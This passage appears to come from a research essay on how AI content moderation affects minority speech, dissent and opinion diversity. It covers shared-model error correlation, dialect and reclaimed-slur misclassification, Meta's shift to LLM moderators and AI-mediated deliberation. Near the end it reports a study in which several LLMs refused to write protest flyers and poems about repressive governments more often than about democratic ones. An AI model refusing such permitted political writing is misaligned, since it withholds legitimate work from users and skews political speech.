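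In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit and found that users complied more and censored themselves less after a bot moderated them than after a person did. This is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that automated moderation is especially likely to discourage speech. Bots probably handle more of the clear-cut breaches, and a study of moderated users can't include people who were too cautious to post at all.

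### One model in many places

An enforcer's mistakes do less harm if the people affected can post somewhere else. Suppose five independent venues each wrongly remove a permitted post with probability 0.2. All five remove it with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, which is about 3 in 10,000 such posts. If all five use one model with the same settings, they make the same mistakes, and the probability is 0.2, or 2,000 in 10,000. Each venue makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, so none could detect the difference from its own records.

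Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, which they call algorithmic monoculture, decisions can get worse on average even if the algorithm is better than what it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order, using either their own recruiter's ranking or a shared, more accurate one. If both use the shared ranking, the firm that hires second often has to take the second name on the list, who can be a worse choice than the person a separate recruiter would have ranked first. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under some general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm gains by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people if neither used it. The loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of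 Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated an upper limit on the loss in another model of hiring and found no grave risk to overall welfare.

Who bears the mistakes matters more for a group's diversity. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) defines outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same individuals or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. Its measure divides the actual rate at which people fail everywhere by the rate expected if errors were independent. The five independent venues would score 1, and the five that share a model would score 0.2 / 0.00032, or 625.

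Bommasani and colleagues' own experiments produced less extreme results. Models trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although the two sets had nearly identical average error rates. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. In the image tests, models trained from scratch were the most homogeneous. The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only groups could miss people whom every system rejects.

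Using models from different companies doesn't restore independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 LLMs on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guesses. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen LLM to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent under independent random rankings. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20 per cent doesn't measure error alone.

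Moderation models also agree more often than not. Majumdar and colleagues gave two models from different developers the full Bluesky policy, and on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The disagreements followed patterns, such as one model classifying a post as rude and the other applying an exception. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) also found that different models can classify the same content differently. Models from the same developer can differ too. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), GPT-4.1 refused in 3.9 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 1.2 per cent.

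Real venues are therefore somewhere between full independence and a single model, but even partly shared errors matter a great deal. Suppose every model wrongly removes the same tenth of permitted posts, and all other mistakes are independent. Each of the five venues can still have an error rate of 20 per cent, but 10 per cent of permitted posts are now removed everywhere, compared with 0.03 per cent if all errors were independent.

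Raghavan has since argued, with Brian Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that the fear of exclusion is mostly misplaced. They point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether or not the firms share an algorithm. They concede that this reply doesn't apply if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score. Content moderation usually resembles the fixed-score case, because a platform doesn't have a fixed number of posts to publish and removing one doesn't make room for another. Their reply works better for a feed that shows each user only the twenty highest-ranked posts.

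Hedden and Raghavan also note that several algorithms can be combined into one. Suppose the five venues shared a moderator that removed a post only when at least three of five independent models voted against it. The chance of wrongful removal at any one venue would fall from 20 to about 6 per cent. But a post wrongly removed from one venue would be removed from all five, so the chance of wrongful removal everywhere would also be about 6 per cent. It would be only 0.03 per cent if each venue used a different one of the five models. Operators may therefore have to choose between making fewer mistakes and leaving people another venue to turn to when a mistake is made.

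### Leaving, copying and lost feedback

Some members respond to a strict rule by leaving. If 10 members of a 20-strong minority leave a group of 100, the minority's share falls from 20 to 11 per cent. Society as a whole needn't become less diverse if they set up their own venue, as Kukathas would hope. But the new venue may not be free to choose its rules. McRae (2025) studied three "alt-tech" social networks after Google required Play Store apps to remove threats and misinformation more strictly in 2022. On the networks exposed to the change, threats fell sharply, and so did some lawful but politically sensitive narratives. McRae found that self-censorship didn't explain these effects. A company that controls access to many venues can therefore narrow what people say on all of them without moderating the posts itself.

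Imitation can enlarge a small initial effect. In the chilling example, people write 80 per cent of the permitted posts they would like to write in the majority dialect and 40 per cent of those in the minority dialect, so the ratio of minority to majority posts falls from 1:10 to 1:20. If newcomers pick up the two dialects in the proportions they see, and enforcement deters the same shares again, the ratio falls to 1:40 and then 1:80. After three rounds the minority dialect makes up about 1 per cent of posts, although no rule refers to it. People also use real dialects outside the platform, so this is closer to a worst case. Such a steep decline is more plausible for habits that people learn mainly online.

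Rule-makers may not notice this, because posts that are never written cannot be wrongly removed. The moderator in the example at first wrongly removes about 29 permitted minority posts, but only about 12 once 60 per cent of permitted minority posts go unwritten. A platform that tracked these wrongful removals would record a large improvement, and its count would fall to zero if the minority stopped posting altogether.

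### How strictness can widen a group

Harassment also silences people. Citron and Penney (2019), in *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, describe how women and marginalised groups retreat from online life when others abuse them or invade their sexual privacy, and argue that law can help them to return. The model of chilling can include this. A member now speaks if

b > f × c + h × k

where b is the benefit of speaking, f is the chance of a wrongful sanction and c its cost, and h is the chance of harassment and k its cost. Suppose that without enforcement a minority member has a 5 per cent chance of harassment at a cost of 30. She expects to lose 1.5, which is more than the benefit of 1, so she keeps quiet. Strict enforcement cuts her chance of harassment to 1 per cent but brings a 3 per cent chance of a wrongful sanction. If a sanction costs 40, her expected loss is 0.3 + 1.2, which is 1.5 again,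 and she is as silent as before for a different reason. If it costs 20, her expected loss is 0.9 and she speaks.

Even enforcement without mistakes could discourage some minorities from posting. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) models users who dislike posts from the opposing ideological camp even when the posts are polite. When a neutral moderator removes toxic posts in this model, the remaining posts get more exposure. Minority authors then attract more hostility from the majority, and some stop writing. The model can't show how often this happens on real platforms, but it shows that civility doesn't guarantee safety from hostility. Users sometimes protect themselves by sharing judgements about whom to block. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) notes that people have used crowd-sourced blocklists to resist dominant norms, so shared judgement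 can also help a minority if its members choose whose judgement to share.

Predictable limits help because cautious people stay well within a limit they are unsure of. Suppose a forum allows criticism up to 80 on a scale of harshness, but members think the limit could be anywhere from 60 to 100. The cautious ones stop at 60. A stricter but clear limit of 70 would let them be more critical, although it would restrict bolder members. This is a practical application of Hayek's case for known general rules.

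Two studies of Reddit suggest that people learn what is allowed from moderation. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, examined 85.5 million posts in two large communities and found that bystanders who saw moderators explain a removal went on to post more. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, reports that users whose posts moderators had removed tended to break the rules less often afterwards. Neither result shows that posts became more varied, because a newcomer who learns the rules might post more often but more conventionally.

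Near-certain detection allows milder penalties, which should make people less afraid to post what the rules permit. Suppose breaking a rule is worth 5 to an offender. Human moderators who check one post in nine catch 10 per cent of breaches, so they need a penalty of 50 to deter him. They also wrongly sanction about 0.33 per cent of permitted minority posts, so an honest minority member loses an average of about 0.17 per post. An AI that checks every post with the same accuracy catches 90 per cent of breaches and wrongly sanctions 3 per cent of permitted posts. It needs a penalty of only about 5.6, at which the honest member still loses about 0.17 per post. If the operator keeps the penalty at 50, she loses 1.5 per post and stops posting.

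Checking more posts therefore doesn't affect the honest member as long as the enforcer lowers the penalty in proportion. She benefits only if the enforcer gets better at telling breaches from permitted posts.

### Silly rules

A group may even benefit from rules that seem pointless. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule silly if following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit. They take an example from ethnographers who lived with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men put only dark feathers on their arrows, but one man used bright feathers and made his arrows unusually long. The others mocked him, and he was the only man who didn't socialise with the rest of the village.

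In the model, two members of a group meet, one as a potential victim and the other as a bystander. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher, someone who punishes breaches. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing. Punishers lose a small amount each time by signalling that they are punishers. Members don't know how many punishers the group contains, and they can leave for good with a payoff of zero. Ignoring the loss from signalling, staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers.

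Silly rules give members more chances to learn how many others punish violations. They add encounters without replacing the important ones, so if 90 per cent of encounters involve silly rules, a member observes ten bystanders for every important encounter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members under three conditions. When 60 per cent were punishers and members were already fairly sure of this, silly rules only burdened members, and groups with many of them collapsed more often. When 60 per cent were punishers but members had lost confidence in this, silly rules that imposed little burden helped. About three-quarters of the groups with 90 per cent silly rules survived 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average, while groups with fewer silly rules did worse. When the share of punishers had actually fallen to 40 per cent, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner,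 which was better for their members.

Silly rules, such as which feathers to put on an arrow, make members of a group behave more alike. They may still preserve differences between groups, since they help groups survive and different groups can choose different rules. But the argument for them is weaker if an AI does the enforcing. Members of the simulated groups need silly rules because they can't otherwise tell whether their neighbours will punish serious breaches. An operator could instead publish how the AI has handled serious breaches, leaving members free to decorate their arrows as they like.

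### When strictness lowers diversity and when it raises it

Stricter enforcement brings a member into the conversation if it prevents more harm to her from harassment (h × k) than it causes her through wrongful sanctions (f × c). Its effect on the group's diversity depends most on the members who are close to giving up. If they mostly belong to a minority that suffers much harassment and the enforcer rarely misreads them, strictness will tend to make the group more varied. If they suffer little harassment but the enforcer often misreads them, strictness will make the group more alike, and a harsher penalty will usually add to this effect until it starts to silence the majority too.

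Even when the enforcer makes no mistakes, how much diversity a group loses depends on how much conduct the rule bans. Almost complete enforcement of a narrow ban on conduct that drives others away does little harm, but a ban on most of what members do is tolerable only if enforcement is lax. The risk of losing diversity also grows when neighbouring venues use similar models, because a member misjudged in one venue will have trouble finding another that judges them correctly.

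## What has AI content moderation done to minority speech and dissent?

Automated moderators often misjudge what minorities write. They have mistaken ordinary Arabic posts for support for terrorism, and have treated slurs as hateful when people were reclaiming them with pride. Evidence that automated moderators suppress dissent is weaker, because few researchers have compared how they treat dissenting posts with how they treat otherwise similar ones. Removing fewer posts wouldn't necessarily help minorities, since abuse also drives them away.

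### From a written rule to a deleted account

A platform writes a rule, such as a ban on hate speech, and the wording determines how much the rule forbids. Software then applies the rule to each post, using either an older classifier or an LLM with the rule in its prompt. An LLM has to work out how the rule applies to unusual cases. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) see a critical gap between the rules platforms write and the way AI enforces them.

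The model often returns a score. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, takes a policy and a post and estimates the probability that the post breaks the policy. The operator sets the threshold for action. A platform with a threshold of 0.5 removes a post that scores 0.6, while one with the same rule and model but a threshold of 0.7 leaves it up. An operator can also set two thresholds and send posts that score between them to human reviewers. The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's moderation, describes this three-way sorting in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*.

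The operator also chooses the sanction for a breach. It may remove the post, reduce the author's visibility or close the account. The author can then appeal to a person or to other software.

Most of a platform's strictness therefore comes from the threshold, the sanction and the appeals process, and a user who reads only the rule learns little about any of them. OpenAI publishes the categories that its Omni-Moderation model scores, but Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, point out that the boundary for a decision isn't visible. Moving the boundary in either direction has drawbacks. According to TechRound, when Meta tuned its filters in early 2025 to make fewer wrongful removals, violent and graphic material rose to roughly 0.09 per cent of viewed content, and Meta attributed part of the rise to the tuning.

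### Arabic posts and the terrorism filter

Facebook, now Meta, disclosed in 2017 that it was using AI to find extremist posts. A year later Mark Zuckerberg told US senators that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content the company removed, AI had flagged 99 per cent before any person saw it (York and McSherry, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how often the AI was right.

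An internal Facebook document from December 2020, which the whistleblower Frances Haugen later leaked, suggested that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 per cent of the time. York and McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, cite the figure in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace* (2026). *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* reports that a Facebook spokesperson said the figure was wrong and that the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

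The 77 per cent probably refers to the posts that the algorithms flagged, not to all nonviolent posts in Arabic. Suppose 300 of every 100,000 Arabic posts support terrorism, and a filter flags all of them and 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 300 posts correctly and 997 wrongly, so 77 per cent of its flags are mistakes.

These mistakes affected political speech in particular. Employees conceded in the leaked files that the system "limits users from participating in political speech" (Israel Hayom, 2021). During the Gaza war of May 2021, Instagram briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa, which refers to a mosque in Jerusalem. The company apologised and said it had confused the mosque with a terrorist group (MPR News, *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, 2021).

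Some of these removals followed from the rules themselves, so better software would not have prevented them. Facebook kept a list of dangerous organisations and individuals, and its policy allowed it to remove posts that criticised, satirised or simply mentioned the listed groups. A reporter in Gaza can hardly cover the news without mentioning Hamas. The Century Foundation's *Social Media War on Terror Unfairly Censors Palestinians and Arabic Speakers* adds that the company put most far-right extremists in a tier that users were allowed to praise. Even if the rules had been enforced without mistakes, they would have treated most far-right extremists differently from groups such as Hamas.

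The 77 per cent figure describes software that is now six years old. York and McSherry write that researchers in the region still report excessive removals, and that users have almost no working way to get a remedy. They also cite a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found that labelled data for languages and dialects such as Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili contained errors and bias, partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke them. A newer model trained on the same labels could repeat the mistakes.

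### Dialects and reclaimed slurs

Researchers found dialect bias in language models before platforms began using LLMs widely for moderation. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes two of the earlier audits. Hofmann and colleagues gave five models pairs of tweets, one in African American English and one in Standard American English, and asked the models to match the writers with adjectives, occupations and criminal sentences. Fleisig and colleagues had native speakers assess how GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 responded to prompts in ten varieties of English. The responses to minority varieties contained more stereotyping and condescension.

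Newer models still favour standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) audited six LLMs. In one example, five of the six preferred to continue a tweet containing the words "But I ain't doing no dishes" with "I'm going to stay in my room" rather than "Imma stay in my room". This preference is different from removing a post, but a model that treats a dialect as something to correct may also misjudge what its speakers mean.

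*Lost in Moderation* tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries. The services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black", to predict hate speech. As a result, they removed too many reclaimed slurs and too many posts that respond to hatred (counter-speech), while missing hatred in coded language. A minority can therefore have its own posts removed and still be exposed to abuse.

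Chance and Chang studied reclaimed slurs, which are hard to moderate because the same word can express friendship or contempt. They used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three words: a slur for Black people, a slur for gay people and an insult for women. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged each post. Chance and Chang then tested whether four moderation systems and four general-purpose models could distinguish reclaimed uses from derogatory ones.

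The systems' agreement with the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They did best on the insult for women and worst on the slur for Black people, where nearly every score was negative and the highest was 0.04. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only after Chance and Chang had added definitions to the prompts.

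WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use of a slur as harmful. Its developers built it mainly for chatbot conversations, so it may be a poor example of what a social network would use. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 is better evidence. It flagged many reclaimed slurs even though its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, which reclaimed slurs don't do. The model therefore applied a broader rule than the one in its policy.

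Rewriting a policy can also have much the same effect as moving the threshold. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. It accepted more reclaimed uses but was more likely to miss real abuse. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. That may be slightly harsh, since scores fell about twice as far for the posts the new sentence was meant to protect.

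Definitions helped some of the other models, made two worse, and made the models' explanations more alike. Without definitions, the models described reclaimed uses of the insult for women as affectionate or playful, and linked the slur for gay people to identity and relationships. With definitions, they explained all three words in terms of identity, camaraderie and pride. Communities reclaim words in different ways, so a moderator with one definition may recognise only the uses that fit it.

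The study's annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a moderator often can't know. The models date from 2024, and stronger ones may do better. The eight systems also differed so much that how a reclaimed slur was treated depended largely on which one a platform had bought. That variety could shrink if platforms buy from the same few suppliers. Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025) summarises a panel that described how a handful of companies develop the models that smaller platforms deploy.

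### Meta hands more decisions to LLMs

In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps, wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and rely less on outside companies that supply human moderators (Meta, 2026). It said that its Community Standards were not changing, so only their enforcement would change. The new systems would work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages.

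In Meta's early results, the AI systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. But whether a post is a scam doesn't depend on its dialect, so success with scams is weak evidence of how well the systems handle satire, protest or reclaimed slurs.

By June, LLMs had replaced about half of all human moderation requests, and Meta planned to exceed 90 per cent for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reported that Meta had trained the models partly on human reviewers' decisions in past appeals. These decisions give the models examples of corrected mistakes, but only from users who appealed.

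Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) describes a Guardian article of November 25, 2026, in which several unnamed Meta employees raised concerns about the company's AI moderation. The employees said the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. Layoffs had left "skeleton teams", some cut by half or two-thirds, and users with complicated cases found it harder to reach anyone who could help. One employee pointed out that software works faster than people and can therefore make mistakes on a greater scale.

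Meta replied that in its own latest tests, the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans on average when acting against content that broke its rules, and found 10 per cent more actual violations. It added that users can appeal, and that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation were baseless (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The Guardian did not publish the data behind Meta's figures.

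Even if the figures are right, an average doesn't show which groups the mistakes affect. Suppose human moderators were wrong about 10 per cent of posts from every group. A 13 per cent improvement would lower the overall rate to 8.7 per cent. The rate for a group that writes 5 per cent of posts could still double to 20 per cent if the rate for everyone else fell to about 8.1 per cent. In 100,000 posts, total mistakes would fall from 10,000 to 8,700, while mistakes about that group would rise from 500 to 1,000. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether this has happened, because the company has published an average without a breakdown by language or community.

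The employee's point about scale is also compatible with Meta's figure. If the AI reviews twice as many posts as people did and its error rate is 13 per cent lower, it makes 74 per cent more mistakes than they did.

Some mistakes have cost people whole accounts. Constantin, drawing on a New York Times investigation, describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, alleging fraud. She appealed, and a week later an automated reply rejected the appeal and said she couldn't request another. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

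More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. That is a fair defence of the new models, but not of the appeals process. These cases don't show that minorities or dissenters are more at risk than others, since journalists choose striking examples and Hanson's business had no obvious politics.

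The Oversight Board has asked for evidence that could settle more of these questions. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, published in March, co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals but urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. On October 1 the Board opened a public consultation, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It asks how LLMs compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, how well the models handle languages with little training data, and how outsiders should audit them. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system and plans to publish guidance for the industry.

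### What people post after a removal

Randomized experiments are the strongest test of whether moderation changes what people write later. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two such trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Filtering changed how visible offensive content was but not how users behaved. This suggests that mild measures may have little chilling effect, but the result may not extend to deleting accounts, which is much more frightening than hiding a comment.

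Other measures do seem to change behaviour. The Nextdoor paper cites a large randomised trial on Twitter in which prompting people to reconsider an offensive reply made them less likely to send it and less likely to write offensive tweets later. It also cites research finding that after a major political account was removed, its followers became less toxic but also less engaged. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) surveys this literature and concludes that no measure works equally well for all users and outcomes. In one study, for example, warning labels were associated with more engagement.

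Reddit offers far more data but no random assignment. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou and colleagues find that bots cause less self-censorship than human moderators, but this result depends on how they define self-censorship. They count a user as self-censoring if the user's posting falls more steeply than it does for 95 per cent of users in an ordinary month, as resisting if moderators intervene unusually often, and as complying if neither happens. A user who returns with blander and more conventional posts therefore counts as complying, although Penney expects a chilling effect to look like this. The strongest self-censorship followed messages from shared "modteam" accounts, which moderators use to write on behalf of the group without naming themselves. An impersonal human authority may therefore discourage people more than a bot does.

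None of this research measured whether users' permitted posts became more alike. Researchers could test this by comparing the spread of the posts' embeddings before and after moderation, and doing the same for similar users who weren't moderated.

### Evidence that moderation protects minorities

Twitter, now X, moderated less after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, cutting much of its safety staff and reinstating suspended accounts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that derogatory terms for gay men became 58 per cent more common and those for transgender people 62 per cent more common, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. In a survey by Amnesty International and two LGBTQ+ organisations, activists reported more intense harassment after the takeover. The platform changed in many ways at once, so weaker moderation may not account for the whole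 increase.

Evidence also comes from platforms and governments that became stricter. The Nextdoor paper cites research finding that after Reddit banned several high-profile communities in 2015, the users who stayed posted less hate speech. Other research linked Germany's NetzDG, a law that obliges platforms to remove illegal content, to fewer hateful posts and fewer hate crimes. The German result matters most here because abusers merely choosing different words online wouldn't explain a fall in hate crime.

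This evidence makes it plausible that moderation brings targeted groups back into discussion, but it is indirect, because the researchers counted abuse and its consequences, not how often its targets posted. A direct test would be to follow members of a targeted group before and after a platform became stricter and check whether they posted more and on more subjects.

Minorities may also want stricter enforcement against abuse that software can't yet recognise. CyberWell (2026), a group that campaigns against antisemitism online, told the Oversight Board's consultation about an Instagram user who celebrated the Holocaust with the number six million and a juice-box emoji, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". Lowering the threshold for removal might catch this post but would also catch more harmless ones. A model that understood the code could remove the post without treating anyone else more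 strictly.

### Is it suppression or error?

Moderation sometimes removes dissenters' speech unintentionally. EFF describes how Facebook removed a whole group that advocated Chechen independence after mistaking it for terrorist or organised criminal activity. Separatists who reject violence use many of the same names and symbols as those who don't, so a crude classifier will confuse them. These errors may harm debate as much as deliberate censorship does, but a better classifier can correct them. Where the rule itself prohibits dissent, a better classifier will enforce it more thoroughly.

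Counts of removed accounts don't show how much AI moderation has suppressed dissent. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, documented 210 incidents of account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the monthly rate, according to a Guardian article described in Bot Mutiny. The incidents often coincided with political events. Meta suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest movement, before the US midterm elections, and restricted accounts that supported President Lula during Brazil's election runoff. Meta said that most of the Brazilian takedowns complied with court orders or electoral rules. Nobody has established how many of the 657 incidents involved AI, and some of the increase may be due to more people reporting incidents to the group.

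Audits with labelled posts, such as those by Chance and Chang and in *Lost in Moderation*, can show that a moderator misreads one community more than another, but they weren't designed to detect political bias. The closest evidence of such bias is the finding that commercial services remove too much counter-speech. Counter-speech is a kind of disagreement, but it usually opposes other users, not those in power.

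A better design changes only the target of the criticism. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) did this by asking models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems criticising various governments. The models refused more than twice as often for repressive governments as for more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). Random error would not produce that pattern. However, the test covered only what models will write, and a model that refuses to write a protest poem might still allow one when moderating posts.

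An auditor could adapt the design to moderation by submitting pairs of permitted posts that differ only in whether they attack the government or the opposition. Writing each pair in two dialects would let the auditor distinguish bias against dissent from bias against a dialect. The removal rates below are invented to show how each bias would appear in the results.

| Permitted post | If the moderator misreads the dialect | If it suppresses dissent |
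|---|---|---|
| Majority dialect, attacks the opposition | 2% | 2% |
| Majority dialect, attacks the government | 2% | 6% |
| Minority dialect, attacks the opposition | 6% | 2% |
| Minority dialect, attacks the government | 6% | 6% |

If most of the government's critics write in the minority dialect, they lose about 6 per cent of their permitted posts whether the system is biased against the dialect or against criticism of the government. A campaign group that collected only their complaints could not tell which bias was at work. It would also need to look at attacks on the government in the majority dialect and attacks on the opposition in the minority dialect.

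Such a test could show that a moderator treats dissent worse, but not that anyone intended this. A model might learn to do it from its training data without its operator noticing. Some employees who spoke to the Guardian could not rule out political considerations in the design of Meta's systems, and one said that AI offered "plausible deniability". Proving intent would require internal records of who changed a rule or threshold and why, and the Guardian described the systems as opaque even to Meta's staff.

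## Does AI-mediated deliberation pull people towards the majority?

An AI mediator can't punish anyone for disagreeing, so if a group's members become more alike during mediation, fear of punishment can't be the cause. Mediation experiments therefore test whether an AI can make people more alike by steering them, and they provide little evidence about enforcement.

In the best-studied system, people moved modestly towards the majority on average, though opinion in many groups shifted towards the minority. In later experiments, a different kind of AI mediator changed what groups decided but didn't significantly increase agreement.

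### From private opinions to a group statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine works like a caucus mediator, who meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, most of whom discussed political questions in groups of about five. A typical question was whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each question took about 15 minutes.

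Each member first spends five minutes writing an opinion, which the others don't see. An LLM reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates. The machine counts these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several winning statements.

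The members then rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite. Each member privately writes a critique of it. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to draft revised statements, which the members also rank. Finally, each member chooses between the first winner and the winning revised statement. The members know that an algorithm wrote the statements, and they never talk to each other.

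DeepMind trained the machine to maximise endorsement, which is how strongly members say they agree with a statement. This training rewards statements that appeal to everyone, but the voting rule can favour the majority. Suppose three members want to lower the voting age and two don't. Candidate statement A supports lowering it, B supports a trial in local elections, and C supports leaving it alone. The three rank the statements A, B, C, and the two rank them C, B, A. The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so A wins, although two members like it least and nobody ranks B last.

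*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) calls the Schulze method "inherently majoritarian" and argues for a rule that lets minorities avoid the statements they most dislike. If each side in the example could strike out its least favourite statement, only B would remain. The choice of rule matters less when every candidate statement is a compromise, because the majority has no one-sided statement to vote for.

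### What mediation did to agreement

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained and promised a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants still preferred the machine's statements 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges also found the machine's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but not significantly different in how well they included the minority's, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The human mediators were amateurs, so a professional might have beaten the machine.

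The more important result for diversity is that participants agreed more after deliberation. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentage of members on one side of a question and the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. Across three cohorts with 1,692 participants, agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such move in every five groups.

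In one cohort, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. A group counted as unanimous if everyone was on the same side, even if one member agreed strongly and another slightly, for opposite reasons. Members reported no change of view in 60 per cent of rounds and a move closer to the group in 30 per cent. They gave their positions in a survey, not in front of the group, so these figures probably reflect their actual opinions better than a show of hands would.

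When 372 other participants read and rated one another's opinions without a group statement, their agreement didn't change. But views converged about as much in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. Having a shared text to react to may therefore matter more than whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The comparison group could read but not reply, so it is a poor stand-in for ordinary discussion. Human groups that deliberate tend to converge. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports that the average distance between members' survey answers started at about 18.8 and fell by about 1.2, or 6 per cent. Some convergence is therefore normal, and an AI mediator could be blamed only if it produced more than a good conversation does.

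Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but opinion on Brexit didn't change.

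The shift on prisons reduced the diversity of opinion, while the shift on asylum increased it. If everyone is counted as either supporting a proposal or not, the entropy of opinion fell from 0.97 to 0.81 bits on prisons and rose from 0.96 to almost exactly 1, its maximum, on asylum. The asylum result also shows that mediation doesn't always favour the side that starts out larger.

Many groups moved in the same direction, possibly because one model was nudging them all. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups whose statements leaned towards a proposal were more likely to move towards it, and found no significant relationship. But the test used only around 125 group discussions and the estimate was positive, so it could have missed a small nudge, which would matter more if the same mediator served thousands of groups.

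### How the text and the members can move in opposite directions

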